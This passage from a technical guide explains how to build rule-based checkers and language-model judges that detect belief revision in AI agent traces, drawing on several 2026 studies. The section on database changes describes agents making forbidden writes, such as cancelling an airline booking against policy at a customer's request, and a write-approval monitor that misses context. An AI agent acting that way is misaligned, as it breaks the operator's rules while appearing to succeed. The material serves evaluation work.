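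The opposite error is to count a revision because the text sounds like one. *ReasonOps* defines a backtracking step as one that opens with a phrase such as "wait" or "wait, no". Lee, Queen and Zou had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge how much each of 1,294 such steps changed. The steps came from answers to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude classed 85.4% as local, meaning that the answering model re-checked one calculation, fact or claim and kept its method. It judged that another 12.8% reopened a particular case and that 1.6%, or about 21 steps, abandoned the strategy. Steps that introduced a hypothesis, often with "alternatively", had a very similar split.

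A verifier that counted every "wait" as a belief revision would therefore count mostly re-checks. But 1.6% should not be treated as the true revision rate, because the "local" class includes some changes of belief along with re-checks that confirmed the first result. For example, a model that re-checks a sum and gets 14 instead of 12 has changed a belief but not its strategy. The models were also answering test questions rather than running experiments, so they received no tool output that could contradict them. Agents may well change strategy more often.

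Revision language also varies with the model. Lee, Queen and Zou trained a classifier on the kinds of step and typical phrases in each trace. It identified which of the 12 models had written the trace 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Comparing models by their revision phrases would partly mean comparing their writing styles.

More backtracking, hedging and hypothesizing in a trace is not a sign of better reasoning. On easy questions, these made up a larger share of the steps in wrong answers than in right ones, and on hard questions there was no significant difference.

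### Wrong answers that look well supported

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, compared the text of traces with a more direct measure of belief. They had three open models of modest size answer multiple-choice questions with access to a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search. Before and after tool use, they made each model pick one option letter without further reasoning and recorded the probability it gave each letter.

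One multiple-choice question was how many ways there are to choose 82 things from 85. The correct option was that two of the other options, the number 98,770 and the expression C(85,3), were both right. The model gave this option a probability of 0.99 before using a tool. Python then confirmed that both were right, but the model switched to the option that contained only the number and gave that a probability of 0.99. Its stated reason was that a single value was more direct. Every tool output in the trace is true and appears to support the final answer, so a judge could easily pass it.

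To find out how common this was, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 label the evidence in 5,725 traces that ended with a wrong answer. The evidence appeared to support the wrong answer in 36.6% of traces, contradicted it in 34.3% and was irrelevant in 27.1%. When the evidence contradicted the answer or was irrelevant, the model still gave that answer a probability of at least 0.8 in 98.2% of cases.

Three experts who read a separate sample of 240 wrong traces found less confidence than the probes did, classing 45.4% as confidently wrong. The difference in samples may explain part of the gap, but the two methods also measure different things. By the final probe, the trace already contains an argument for an answer, which probably raises the probability of that answer whatever the evidence. Agreement among the experts was only moderate to good, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

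Zhao and colleagues also modelled how a tool result moves a belief. They used log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are positive when a probability $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Let $\eta$ be the log-odds of the right answer before the tool call, $\nu$ the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and $\lambda$ the weight the model gives to that evidence, from 0 to 1. The new log-odds are

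$$\rho = (1-\lambda)\,\eta + \lambda\,\nu.$$

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the evidence alone would suggest 0.10, giving the evidence a weight of one half lowers the probability to 0.77. A weight of three quarters lowers it to 0.38, and the model will probably change its answer. Whenever the evidence supports the right answer less strongly than the model already did, giving the evidence any weight lowers the probability of the right answer.

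The data fit this prediction fairly well. In the main model, the answer went from right to wrong in 15.2% of the cases where the earlier belief was stronger than the support typical of similar cases after tool use, and in 0.5% of the others. Some of this difference is expected, because a model that is nearly certain of the right answer has little room to become more certain. When Zhao and colleagues randomly shuffled the changes in belief among the cases, the probability of the right answer still fell from above one half to below it in 6.1% of the high-belief cases, or in 10.2% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. Without shuffling, this happened in 15.3% of the high-belief cases, so the effect remains but is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

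The way a harness presents evidence also affects how often models revise their answers. Zhao and colleagues inserted a false clue into questions that the models had answered correctly and confidently, and varied only the words that introduced it. On average, models changed their answer in 69.2% of cases when the prompt suggested that their earlier reasoning might have overlooked the clue. The rate fell to 49.8% when the clue was presented as a tool's report, and to 19.1% when the report came with a warning that tools can be wrong. These rates are unusually high because the questions came from cases where tool use had already misled one of the models. But the differences show why a revision rate from one harness may not hold in another, and why the verifier should receive the prompt as well as the tool output.

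### Measuring belief from probabilities

A probe with option letters works only if the options are fixed. For open answers, researchers can instead track the probability that the model gives to the true answer after each turn. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* did this for Twenty Questions, a game in which the player has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, used the same kind of measure. After each turn $t$, they added the words "Is the secret" to the game so far and calculated the probability $b_t$ that the model would continue with the secret word. The change in belief is

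$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log b_t - \log b_{t-1}.$$

This formula measures ratios, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as 2.3 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 as only 0.7, although the second is much larger in absolute terms.

The findings of the two studies seem to conflict on Qwen3, a family of open models. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* reports that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs, even after controlling for question quality. Auzina and colleagues found that the probability two small Qwen3 models assigned to the secret word rose steadily, and rose more in successful games. Both findings could be right, since a probability can rise steadily but by far less than the evidence justifies. The models Auzina and colleagues tested were also reading games that another model had played, so the result shows how they respond to evidence but not how their beliefs change while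 they choose their own questions.

Auzina and colleagues tested whether the measure was useful by generating eight possible questions at each turn and asking the one that most increased the probability of the secret word. The models won more games this way. This supports the measure less than it seems to, because choosing the question required knowing the secret word, and the choice may have revealed some information about it.

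The method works only if somebody knows the true answer, which rules out open research questions. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for closed models. The probe must come after the same text that the agent had in front of it, including any reasoning that the company withholds. Wording matters because the model splits probability among different names for the same answer, such as "lead" and "Pb". Auzina and colleagues ran their models without written thinking to keep whole games short enough for training, so their results do not show how beliefs change within a long chain of thought.

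Tracking only the true answer can also miss what the agent believed before. In the silver and lead trace, a jump in the probability of lead at step 4 would show that the agent responded when the precipitate dissolved, but not that it had previously thought the ion was silver. The probability might have shifted from mercury, or from no particular ion. The builder would need to track the probability of silver too to tell these cases apart.

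*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) follows a whole list of candidates and calculates the entropy of their probabilities,

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_c p_t(c)\log p_t(c),$$

which falls as the model narrows the list. Entropy is a good measure of uncertainty but a poor detector of revision. An agent that moves from 90% silver and 10% lead to 10% silver and 90% lead has reversed its belief, yet the entropy is exactly the same. A builder should therefore keep the separate probabilities.

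When a model is closed, a second model can estimate its beliefs. In *GuessingGame* (2025), a language model reads each question and answer and scores the concepts that fit them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. This method doesn't need the player's own probabilities, but it measures what a reader would conclude from the game, which the player may have missed.

Even a good probe doesn't show why a belief changed or whether the agent acts on it. An agent might give lead a probability of 0.9 when probed and still go on testing for silver, so probabilities work better alongside the text than in place of it. With an open model, a builder could probe a sample of traces before and after each point where the agent had reason to revise its belief, and count how often the leading hypothesis changed without any mention in the text. That count would roughly estimate how many silent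 revisions a text-based verifier misses.

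## Writing programmatic checkers

The simplest way to find stated changes of belief is to search a trace for phrases such as "wait" or "I was wrong". More elaborate checkers look for repeated tool calls, follow a value from step to step, check the order of events, or compare what an agent changed in a database with what it should have changed. Rules about actions are generally more reliable than rules about wording, but they reveal less about what the agent believed.

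### Phrase lists

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained open models to predict the products of chemical reactions and used a phrase list to measure how often the smaller model reconsidered. They counted every whole-word match in the model's written reasoning, ignoring case, and classed a trace with at least one match as backtracking. The list covered reversals ("wait", "oops", "I was wrong"), revisions ("rather than", "let me redo") and alternatives ("another possibility"). They finalized the list before running any experiment that used it, so they could not adjust it to get a better result.

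The word "wait" made up 87% of the reversal matches, so that part of the measure mostly counted one word. Excluding "wait" lowered the total for Qwen3-8B, the starting model, from 11.9 to 6.2 matches per 1,000 tokens. Other phrases on the list are ambiguous. For example, the rule would record a revision in "the nitrogen attacks the carbon rather than the oxygen", which describes a reaction.

Aneesh and colleagues had not checked the list against human labels, and used it only to compare conditions. Even those comparisons can mislead. When they asked one of their trained models to consider alternatives, matches rose from 0.27 to 0.66 per 1,000 tokens, but accuracy did not improve. The prompt may simply have encouraged the model to use words like "alternatively".

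Phrase lists can do better than this. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used a short pattern that matched "wait", "mistake", "recalculat", "let me re" and a few similar strings in mathematical reasoning. In a manual check of 100 matches, 94% were genuine self-corrections or recalculations, and the false matches were phrases like "let me rewrite". This figure counts recalculations that only confirm the first result as genuine. It also measures only precision, the share of flagged cases that are right. Finding out how many self-corrections the pattern missed would require reading text with no matches.

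Some rules detect a change of mind without relying on words. Aneesh and colleagues also extracted every molecular structure that a model wrote, ignored the starting materials, and counted a change whenever a structure differed from the one before. They found changes in only 7% to 11% of traces. Many of these changes were probably not changes of mind, because a model describing a reaction step by step writes the intermediate structures too.

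*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) has a cleaner rule, for models that reason in internal states instead of text. A reversal occurs if one answer leads for at least three steps in a row, and a different answer later leads for at least three and is the final answer. The three-step minimum excludes brief switches between two close candidates. One version of the model reversed itself in 32% of cases, and 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer. A builder could apply the same rule to an ordinary agent by probing it for an answer after every step, if the question has a fixed list of options.

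### Repeated calls and tracked values

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested how well several rules describe what happens in a trace. They gave agents school-level arithmetic problems and a calculator rigged to have a 15% chance of returning a wrong number on each call. Wrong whole numbers were off by 1 or 2 or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and other wrong numbers were off by 5%. The prompt told the agents to use the calculator but did not warn them that it could be wrong.

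A pilot with six models and 30 problems was followed by a larger test with eight models and up to 1,000 traces each. The calculator's correct output and its actual output were known for every call, and the value the agent used afterwards was known in most cases.

One rule looked for verification, meaning that the agent checked a result:

```
if a step calls an expression already called in an earlier step:
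    label the trace "re-checked"
else if the text contains a phrase such as "verify" or "double-check":
    label the trace "claimed only"
```

Another rule tracked each faulty value through the rest of the trace:

```
for each faulty call:
    search the next 30 steps for the faulty value and the true value
    if the faulty value reaches the final answer,
       or appears and the true value does not:   "used"
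    else if the true value appears:              "replaced"
    else:                                        "inconclusive"
```

The search covers later tool inputs, the agent's text and the final answer. A third rule, which builds on the tracker, records a quiet replacement if the agent replaced the value, never ran the same call again and, in its next two thoughts, used none of 19 phrases that suggest it had noticed a problem.

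In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next thought, without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the error, and got the right final answer. The tracker recorded a replacement, and the verification rule recorded no check. Both labels follow their rules, but someone who saw only the second label would not know that the agent had avoided the error.

Quiet replacements ranged from 10% of the decidable faults for Nemotron-3-Ultra (101 of 1,006) to 85% for Mistral-Large-3 (201 of 237). The share for Claude Opus 4.8 was 57%. These figures may overstate how often models replaced a value without noticing the error, because some models' withheld reasoning could mention it.

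Agents that rarely re-check can therefore differ widely in how often they use a faulty value. Mistral-Large-3 re-ran a calculation in 6 of 660 traces and Llama-3.1-70B in none of 1,000, but Mistral used the faulty value in 10% of decidable cases and Llama in 63%.

Some quiet replacements are not silent revisions, because the agent had no belief to revise. In Mittal's experiment, for example, a model that can calculate 2 × 3 = 6 probably never held the belief that the answer was 5.

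Giving each call a random chance of a planted fault can also bias the analysis, because agents that are stuck make more calls and so receive more faults. Comparing Nemotron's traces with and without faults suggested that faults lowered its accuracy by about 26 points. When Adeniji and colleagues instead compared traces by whether the first call was faulty, which an agent cannot influence, the drop was 8.4 points.

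### Comparing the labels with human judgement

One of the researchers reviewed 90 of the 180 pilot traces. On verification, the reviewer and the rule agreed on 67 of 81 comparable traces (83%). But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.29.

The reviewer found genuine checks in only 6 of the 81 traces. The published counts imply that the rule recorded a check in 16 traces and that the reviewer accepted only 4 of those. A rule that never recorded a check would have agreed with the reviewer in 75 traces, more than the real rule did.

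In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule recorded a check that the reviewer did not accept. The rule treats every repeated call as a check, even when the agent is stuck in a loop. Nemotron, which looped most, accounted for 10 of the 14. In the other two disagreements, the agent said that a result was wrong and explained why, but the rule recorded no check because the agent did not rerun the calculation.

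A better rule could ignore an expression that the agent calls many times. But more precise code will help little until somebody defines a check more precisely, because people also disagree about what counts as one. Two annotators who could not see the automatic labels read 40 randomly chosen pilot traces. Their kappa was 0.28 and −0.18 with the rule, and only 0.29 with each other.

The rule for quiet replacements did better. Depending on the annotator, 75% to 87% of the cases it flagged were quiet replacements, but it found only an estimated 50% to 71% of the ones the annotators identified. Some misses occurred because the rule excludes cases where the agent ran the same call again. One annotator counted 8 such cases as quiet replacements.

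The review also exposed faults in the value tracker. It could not follow a value into a compound expression or recognize one restated in the agent's text. It also read "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, and so missed that the agent had reused a faulty 142. Adeniji and colleagues fixed these problems and scored the same pilot traces again:

| | Inconclusive faults, old tracker | Inconclusive faults, revised tracker |
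|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 of 155 | 6 of 155 |

Revising the tracker changed the denominator of any rate calculated over decidable faults, even though the agents' behaviour was the same. For gpt-oss-20b, the denominator rose from 5 faults to 15. If one model had been scored with the old tracker and another with the revised one, part of any difference between them would have come from the code. Reports should therefore state the checker's version, and builders who change a rule should re-score the old traces.

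The revised tracker agreed with the reviewer in all 19 comparable traces, but the researchers had used those traces to improve it, so the test favored the tracker. Of the two annotators who worked without the labels, one agreed with the tracker in 17 of 20 traces and the other in 17 of 18.

### The same calculator in chemistry

Models can do much of the arithmetic in school problems without a calculator, so Adeniji and colleagues added a task whose answers the models could not easily work out themselves. Five models answered 280 questions about the energies and other properties of 22 molecules. They could search for a molecule, retrieve a stored property and use the same calculator. All three tools sometimes returned planted faults.

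The re-checking that was routine for three of the models in arithmetic disappeared:

| Model | Re-ran a faulty calculation: arithmetic | Chemistry | Used the wrong result: arithmetic | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 0% | 4% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 41% | 0% | 3% | 72% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 1% | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 0% | 63% | 75% |

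The size of the change is uncertain because the arithmetic and chemistry faults were different. The arithmetic faults were mostly small whole numbers that were off by 1 or 2, whereas the chemistry faults were values with several decimal places that were off by 5%. An error in −46.2465 is harder to notice than one in 2 × 3 = 5.

Agents relied on retrieved values even more. They used a wrong one in 681 of 702 decidable cases (97%) and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. A second lookup would usually have returned the right value, because each call had an independent 15% chance of a fault. Without a second lookup, most of these traces contain nothing to prompt a revision, so a low revision rate here would not show that the agents ignored contrary evidence.

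### Unfinished runs and lost answers

A checker also depends on the code that runs the agent and reads its answer. In the arithmetic task, the checker judged correctness by comparing the number after the last "FINAL ANSWER:" with the known answer. This method fails if the agent never reaches an answer or writes it in another form.

Nemotron was correct in 83.1% of its 1,000 runs, but 79 runs hit the step limit and another 49 stopped without an answer. Among the runs that produced an answer, 95.3% were correct. A report needs both figures because the first measures how often the agent succeeds within the step limit and the second measures how often its answers are right.

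Other failures had little to do with the agent. In chemistry, the server sometimes returned gpt-oss-20b's tool calls as plain text, which stopped the run. The model's accuracy without planted faults was 52% when these runs were scored as wrong answers, and 97% in the runs that the server handled correctly. Llama left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry traces, but 17 of those gave the correct value in a sentence.

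Excluding failed runs is safe only if the failures are unrelated to the behaviour under study. For Mistral, 340 of 1,000 arithmetic runs ended in a server error. Adeniji and colleagues showed that 319 of these errors happened before the agent received any tool output, so the planted faults could not have caused them. The problems in the excluded runs may still have been harder or easier than the rest. A builder should at least label "wrong", "censored" and "server error" separately, so readers can calculate the rate in more than one way.

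### Ordering rules in temporal logic

Many questions about procedure concern order, such as whether an agent confirmed that a customer was eligible before it issued a refund. Temporal logic is a compact way to write rules like this. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapted it to the traces of tool-using agents. Two of its operators are $\mathsf{G}$, which means "at every step from here on", and $\mathsf{F}$, which means "at this step or a later one". For example,

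$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some point.

It is easy to write a rule that is slightly wrong. AgentLTL has a ready-made condition, Before(check, refund), which is true if the first check comes before the first refund. It is false if either never happens, so an agent that checked and correctly refused a refund would break the rule. A better version uses the operator $\mathsf{W}$, or "weak until":

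$$\neg\text{refund} \;\mathsf{W}\; \text{check}.$$

This requires that no refund happens until a check has happened, and it is also true if the agent never issues a refund.

To score a whole trace, Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight, add up the weights of the broken rules, divide by the total weight and subtract the result from 1. In their benchmark, they chose to count a rule about the overall order of calls four times as much as one about the exact values in a call, so that one arithmetic slip does not lower the score too much.

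Compliance and correctness often did not match. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score (0.87 against 0.74) but was right in only 43% of runs. The program derived the rules from one reference run per problem, so an agent that took another valid route would score lower. This is acceptable when the procedure is mandatory, but poor for judging open-ended work.

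A harness can enforce some rules while the agent is running by blocking forbidden calls. It cannot do this with a rule that requires the agent to do something eventually, because the agent might still do it later. If a step limit censors a run after a search but before the required citation, the trace breaks such a rule even if the agent was about to comply.

A rule for belief revision could be

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refuted}(h) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{dropped}(h)),$$

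where $h$ is a hypothesis. The temporal part is simple, but a program also has to decide when evidence refutes $h$ and when the agent drops it. In the silver and lead trace, a builder could write a narrower rule that if the precipitate dissolves on heating, the final answer must not be silver. The trace passes, but so would a trace by an agent that had never considered silver.

The general formula is also vacuously true of any trace in which nothing refutes $h$, which is another reason to calculate the rate only over traces where something refutes it.

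Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem with a rule for grounding, meaning that an answer is supported by what the agent read. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 collections of Python code. The rule required every file path, function name and identifier in the answer to appear in a file that the agent opened. An answer such as "I don't know" contains no names, so it passes. When the prompt told the agents to refuse rather than guess, 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals.

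Across 1,917 traces, the rule classified 20.9% of answers as grounded, while a language-model judge that read the same traces classified only 6.4% as grounded. They agreed in 77.6% of cases, mostly because both rejected most answers, and their kappa was 0.09. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. This contradicts their figures, which imply that both accepted only about 2.5% of all answers and that the judge alone accepted about another 4%.

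The judge and the rule may have disagreed partly because they applied different definitions. The judge could accept a file name that appeared in any tool result, including a directory listing, but the rule required the agent to have opened the file. The rule could also pass wrong answers. If an agent opened a file and wrongly named it as the location of a function, the rule counted the name as grounded. So neither 20.9% nor 6.4% is a good estimate of how many answers were properly supported.

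### Expected and actual changes to a database

When an agent's job is to change records, a checker can ignore the text and look at what changed. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a very small check of this kind on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It compares whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, with whether the agent made one:

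| | Agent wrote to the database | Agent did not write |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a write | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no write | Forbidden write | Correct refusal |

In a typical forbidden write, the agent cancels a booking at a customer's request even though the airline's policy does not allow it. The transcript looks like a success because the conversation is polite and the customer gets what they wanted.

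Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 runs and found 11 forbidden writes. The check caught all 11. A judge built on GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 or 11 of them, whether or not it received the policy or the full transcript. The judge was consistent, giving the same verdict twice in 98.2% of all runs.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the agent had written to the database in a task that called for no write. The second condition is the check itself, so the check could not have missed any of the 11. A fairer test includes all 53 runs in which the annotators found something wrong with the decision to write or not to write:

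| Verifier | Forbidden writes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write check | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |

All three judges in the table received the full transcript. The write check is much better than the weak judge and raises few false alarms. The stronger judge caught more of the 53 wrong decisions but also failed more correct runs, and with the policy document it failed most of the correct runs. The check missed 29 wrong decisions. In 25 of these, the agent made a write when the task called for one but got the content or timing wrong.

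The check also had an advantage over the judges, which were not given the existing labels for whether each task called for a write. A company could create such labels for routine types of request, but this would be harder when the right action depends on details that emerge during the conversation.

Comparing changes is weakest when the right outcome is no change. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the runs of medical agents, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. In runs without planted faults, a rule-based checker that looked at individual steps found 9 cases where an agent was right not to place an order but had never retrieved the test result needed to justify that decision.

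A simple rule can also cause errors when it prepares text for a model. Im tested a safeguard in which a language model had to approve each write, based on a digest that kept the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one run, an order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest omitted it. The safeguard rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status, and the run ended without the change.

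### Which questions suit rules

The annotators in the calculator study found some questions much easier than others. Of the faults that both could decide, they agreed on which value the agent carried forward in 32 of 35, but on whether the agent had quietly replaced a value in only 24 of 42. The first question is about a number in the trace, while the second also requires judging whether the agent acknowledged the error.

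Rules work well for questions that recorded events can answer, such as whether an agent called a tool, reused a number, did two things in the right order or changed a record. They are poor at deciding whether an agent repeated a call because it had doubts, whether a paragraph of results refutes a hypothesis, or whether "hmm, that's odd" is the start of a change of mind.

Belief revision can be made to suit rules if the experiment supplies the missing information. A builder can use the same layout as the write check:

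| | Belief changed | Belief stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence calls for a change | Warranted revision | Missed revision |
| Evidence does not call for a change | Unwarranted revision | Belief correctly kept |

The builder needs to control the evidence to choose the row, as Xu and colleagues did with their circuit puzzles. Choosing the column requires the agent to state its answer before and after the evidence, or to keep a log of its hypotheses. A few lines of code can then label every case. In an ordinary trace, a rule can still find passages to read, such as a tool result that contains a known refuting observation, but a person or a model has to decide what the agent believed.

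## Building language-model judges and trained scorers

When no rule can decide what an agent believed, researchers usually have a language model judge the trace using written instructions. Several choices in those instructions can each raise or lower the measured rate of belief revision. For most of these choices, the direction of the effect given here follows from how the labels are counted, rather than from experiments that varied one choice at a time.

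### The question and the scale

Small differences in instructions can change what counts as a shift in reasoning. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched for "reasoning shifts" in more than a million traces of models solving mathematics problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Their judge recorded a shift if the model corrected a hypothesis, chose a new candidate answer, resolved a contradiction or changed its method. The people who checked the judge were told to look only for a clear change of method and ignore small fixes. If a model replaced a wrong hypothesis but kept its method, that would be a shift only under the judge's instructions.

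A broader question gives a higher revision rate. Hints about how often revisions occur probably affect the rate too. The judge's prompt included the words "Be conservative; these events are rare", which should lower the rate. A prompt to "find where the agent changes its mind" should raise it, because it implies that the agent does so at least once.

Verifiers and human annotators can disagree more over a criterion's wording than over the evidence. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) compared their verifier, Sauron, with human labels on 2,586 criteria, such as whether an agent consulted a bank account before reporting a total. They reviewed all 65 disagreements and found that 62 were about how to read the criterion, not about what had happened. Sauron applied the stricter reading in 48 cases. A strict reading of "the agent revised its belief" lowers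 the reported belief-revision rate.

The builder also chooses between yes-or-no labels and grades. Turning grades into a revision rate requires a cut-off, which can affect the rate more than the choice of judge does. Suppose a judge grades 100 traces from 0 (no revision) to 3 (clear revision), and gives 60 traces a 0, 15 a 1, 15 a 2 and 10 a 3. The revision rate is 40%, 25% or 10%, depending on whether the lowest grade counted as a revision is 1, 2 or 3. Grades are still useful if the report gives the rate at each cut-off. Yes-or-no labels also depend on a cut-off, but the judge sets it and nobody can see where it is.

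### Passes, quotations and defaults

A judge that reads a long trace once and gives one verdict will probably miss some revisions, which lowers the reported revision rate. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier findings that models become less accurate as their input gets longer and as the relevant evidence is closer to the middle of that input.

Judging each step separately should find more revisions, but it also gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of steps as revisions, and its errors are independent, a 30-step trace without any revision has a $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or 45%, chance of at least one false alarm. Counting every trace with at least one positive step would then raise the revision rate a lot. A second pass can correct some of these errors, but it can only lower the rate if it re-reads only the positive labels, and can only raise it if it re-reads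 only the negatives. Ríos-García and colleagues also used two stages for their 26% figure, but they first labelled steps and then linked them in a graph.

Requiring a judge to quote the trace usually lowers the reported belief-revision rate. The judge might have to quote the old belief, the evidence against it and the new belief. A program can then check that the quotations appear in the trace in that order, which removes invented ones. But a silent revision contains no retraction to quote, so the rubric will exclude every silent revision unless it accepts a later action or answer as evidence of the new belief. An agent's written reasoning can also sway a judge.

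Judges fail to reach a verdict more often when they have to name their evidence, as Sheshanarayana and Goli found with shortened traces. Counting those cases as "no revision" lowers the revision rate, and counting them as "revision" raises it. The wording of the criterion can reverse the effect of a default. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of time or tokens before reaching a verdict. This lowers the revision rate if the criterion is "the agent gave up the refuted hypothesis", but raises it if the criterion is "the agent kept the refuted hypothesis".

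A third label, "undecided", avoids the problem. If a judge labels 20 of 100 traces as containing a revision and 10 as undecided, researchers can report a revision rate between 20% and 30%.

### Which model judges, and how many times

Judges based on different models vary widely in quality. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested 13 models as judges of 516 agent runs involving web searches, files, databases and office software. They scored each judge by F1, which combines precision $P$ with sensitivity $R$ (usually called recall in this context):

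$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Without tools, the judges' F1 scores (out of 100) ranged from 53.5 for GPT-5.1 to 75.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are now about a year old. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a judge flags too much or too little, so changing the judge model can raise or lower the revision rate. A weak judge may treat every "wait" as a revision, or may not know enough chemistry to notice that a result refutes a hypothesis. Models can also favor their own text, which could distort a comparison between agents if the judge and one of the agents use the same model.

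Builders often run a judge several times and combine the labels. A majority vote makes each trace more likely to get the label that the judge gives it more often. If a judge labels a borderline trace as containing a revision in 30% of runs, a majority of five runs will do so only 16% of the time. Voting therefore tends to lower the reported revision rate when revisions are rare and hard to spot. For the same trace, the chance of counting a revision is 83% if only one of the five runs has to find it, and 0.2% if all five do.

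Running a judge several times does not remove an error that every run shares. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave their judge five differently worded prompts, and the labels agreed 98% to 99% of the time. Chance agreement would have been about 95%, because nearly every label was "no shift". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.66 and 0.77. This is fairly consistent, but all five prompts required an explicit cue for a shift to count, so all five would miss a silent revision.

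### A rubric for the silver and lead trace

The following rubric asks about one occasion for revising at a time. The builder fills in the first line.

```
Belief: the ion is silver.        Evidence: step 4.

1. Did the agent hold this belief before the evidence arrived?
   yes / only as a guess / no     Quote the agent.
2. Does the evidence count against the belief?
   yes / no / cannot tell         Quote the tool output.
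3. Did the agent give up the belief afterwards?
   yes / no / cannot tell         Quote a thought, action or answer.
4. Did the agent say that it had changed its mind?
   yes / no                       Quote the agent.

A re-check that confirms the belief is not a change of mind.
```

A few lines of code turn the answers into a label. If the answer to question 1 is not "yes", or the answer to question 2 is "no", the code leaves the occasion out of the denominator. For the remaining occasions, an answer of "cannot tell" gives the label "undecided". Otherwise, the answer to question 3 determines whether the label is a revision or a missed revision, and the answer to question 4 determines whether a revision is labelled stated or silent.

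For the silver and lead trace, a judge could quote "the ion is probably silver" for question 1 and "the precipitate dissolves" for question 2. The second quotation counts against silver only if the judge knows that silver chloride doesn't dissolve in hot water, so a builder might add that fact to the rubric. For question 3, the judge could quote the final answer, lead. There is nothing to quote for question 4. The label is a silent revision, but small changes to the rubric would give other labels:

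| Change to the rubric | Label |
|---|---|
| None | Silent revision |
| "Probably" does not count as holding a belief | Left out |
| Only stated revisions count | No revision |
| The judge lacks the chemistry, and "cannot tell" counts as "no revision" | No revision |

A model used to find occasions for belief revision may detect refuting evidence more easily when the agent reacts to it. The occasions that the agent ignored would then be missing from the denominator, and the revision rate would be too high. It is safer to find the occasions from the tool outputs alone, with the agent's later thoughts hidden.

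### A detector that leans towards "no"

The detector in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* combines a phrase list with a language-model judge. It processes each trace as follows:

1. A program extracts the model's reasoning and keeps at most 4,096 characters.
2. It searches for cues such as "wait", "actually", "I was wrong" and "dead end". If it finds none, the label is FALSE.
3. If it finds a cue, GPT-4o reads the reasoning and looks for a material change, such as a rejected hypothesis or a new method. It returns a verdict, its confidence and short excerpts from before and after the first cue.
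4. If the verdict is negative, uncertain or unreadable, or if the call to GPT-4o fails, the label is FALSE.

The silver and lead trace would stop at step 2 because it contains none of the cues. GPT-4o would never see it.

The estimate is low by design because nearly every safeguard can change a TRUE label to FALSE but not the reverse. A real shift counts only if it comes with a listed phrase, falls within the first 4,096 characters and is labelled TRUE by a judge set up to treat shifts as rare. The character limit probably made little difference for the models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained on mathematics, because they capped those models' output at 750 tokens. In a long agent trace, the limit would exclude most of the run.

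Using two filters in a row also lowers sensitivity. If the phrase list passes a share $s_1$ of the real shifts and the judge accepts a share $s_2$ of those, the detector's sensitivity is $s_1 s_2$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain a real shift, the phrase list passes 60 of them, and the judge accepts 48 of those. If the phrase list also passes 225 of the other 900 traces, and the judge wrongly accepts 9 of these, the reported rate is 5.7% instead of 10%. The reported rate can still be too high if the judge accepts enough false positives, but these can only come from the traces the phrase list passes.

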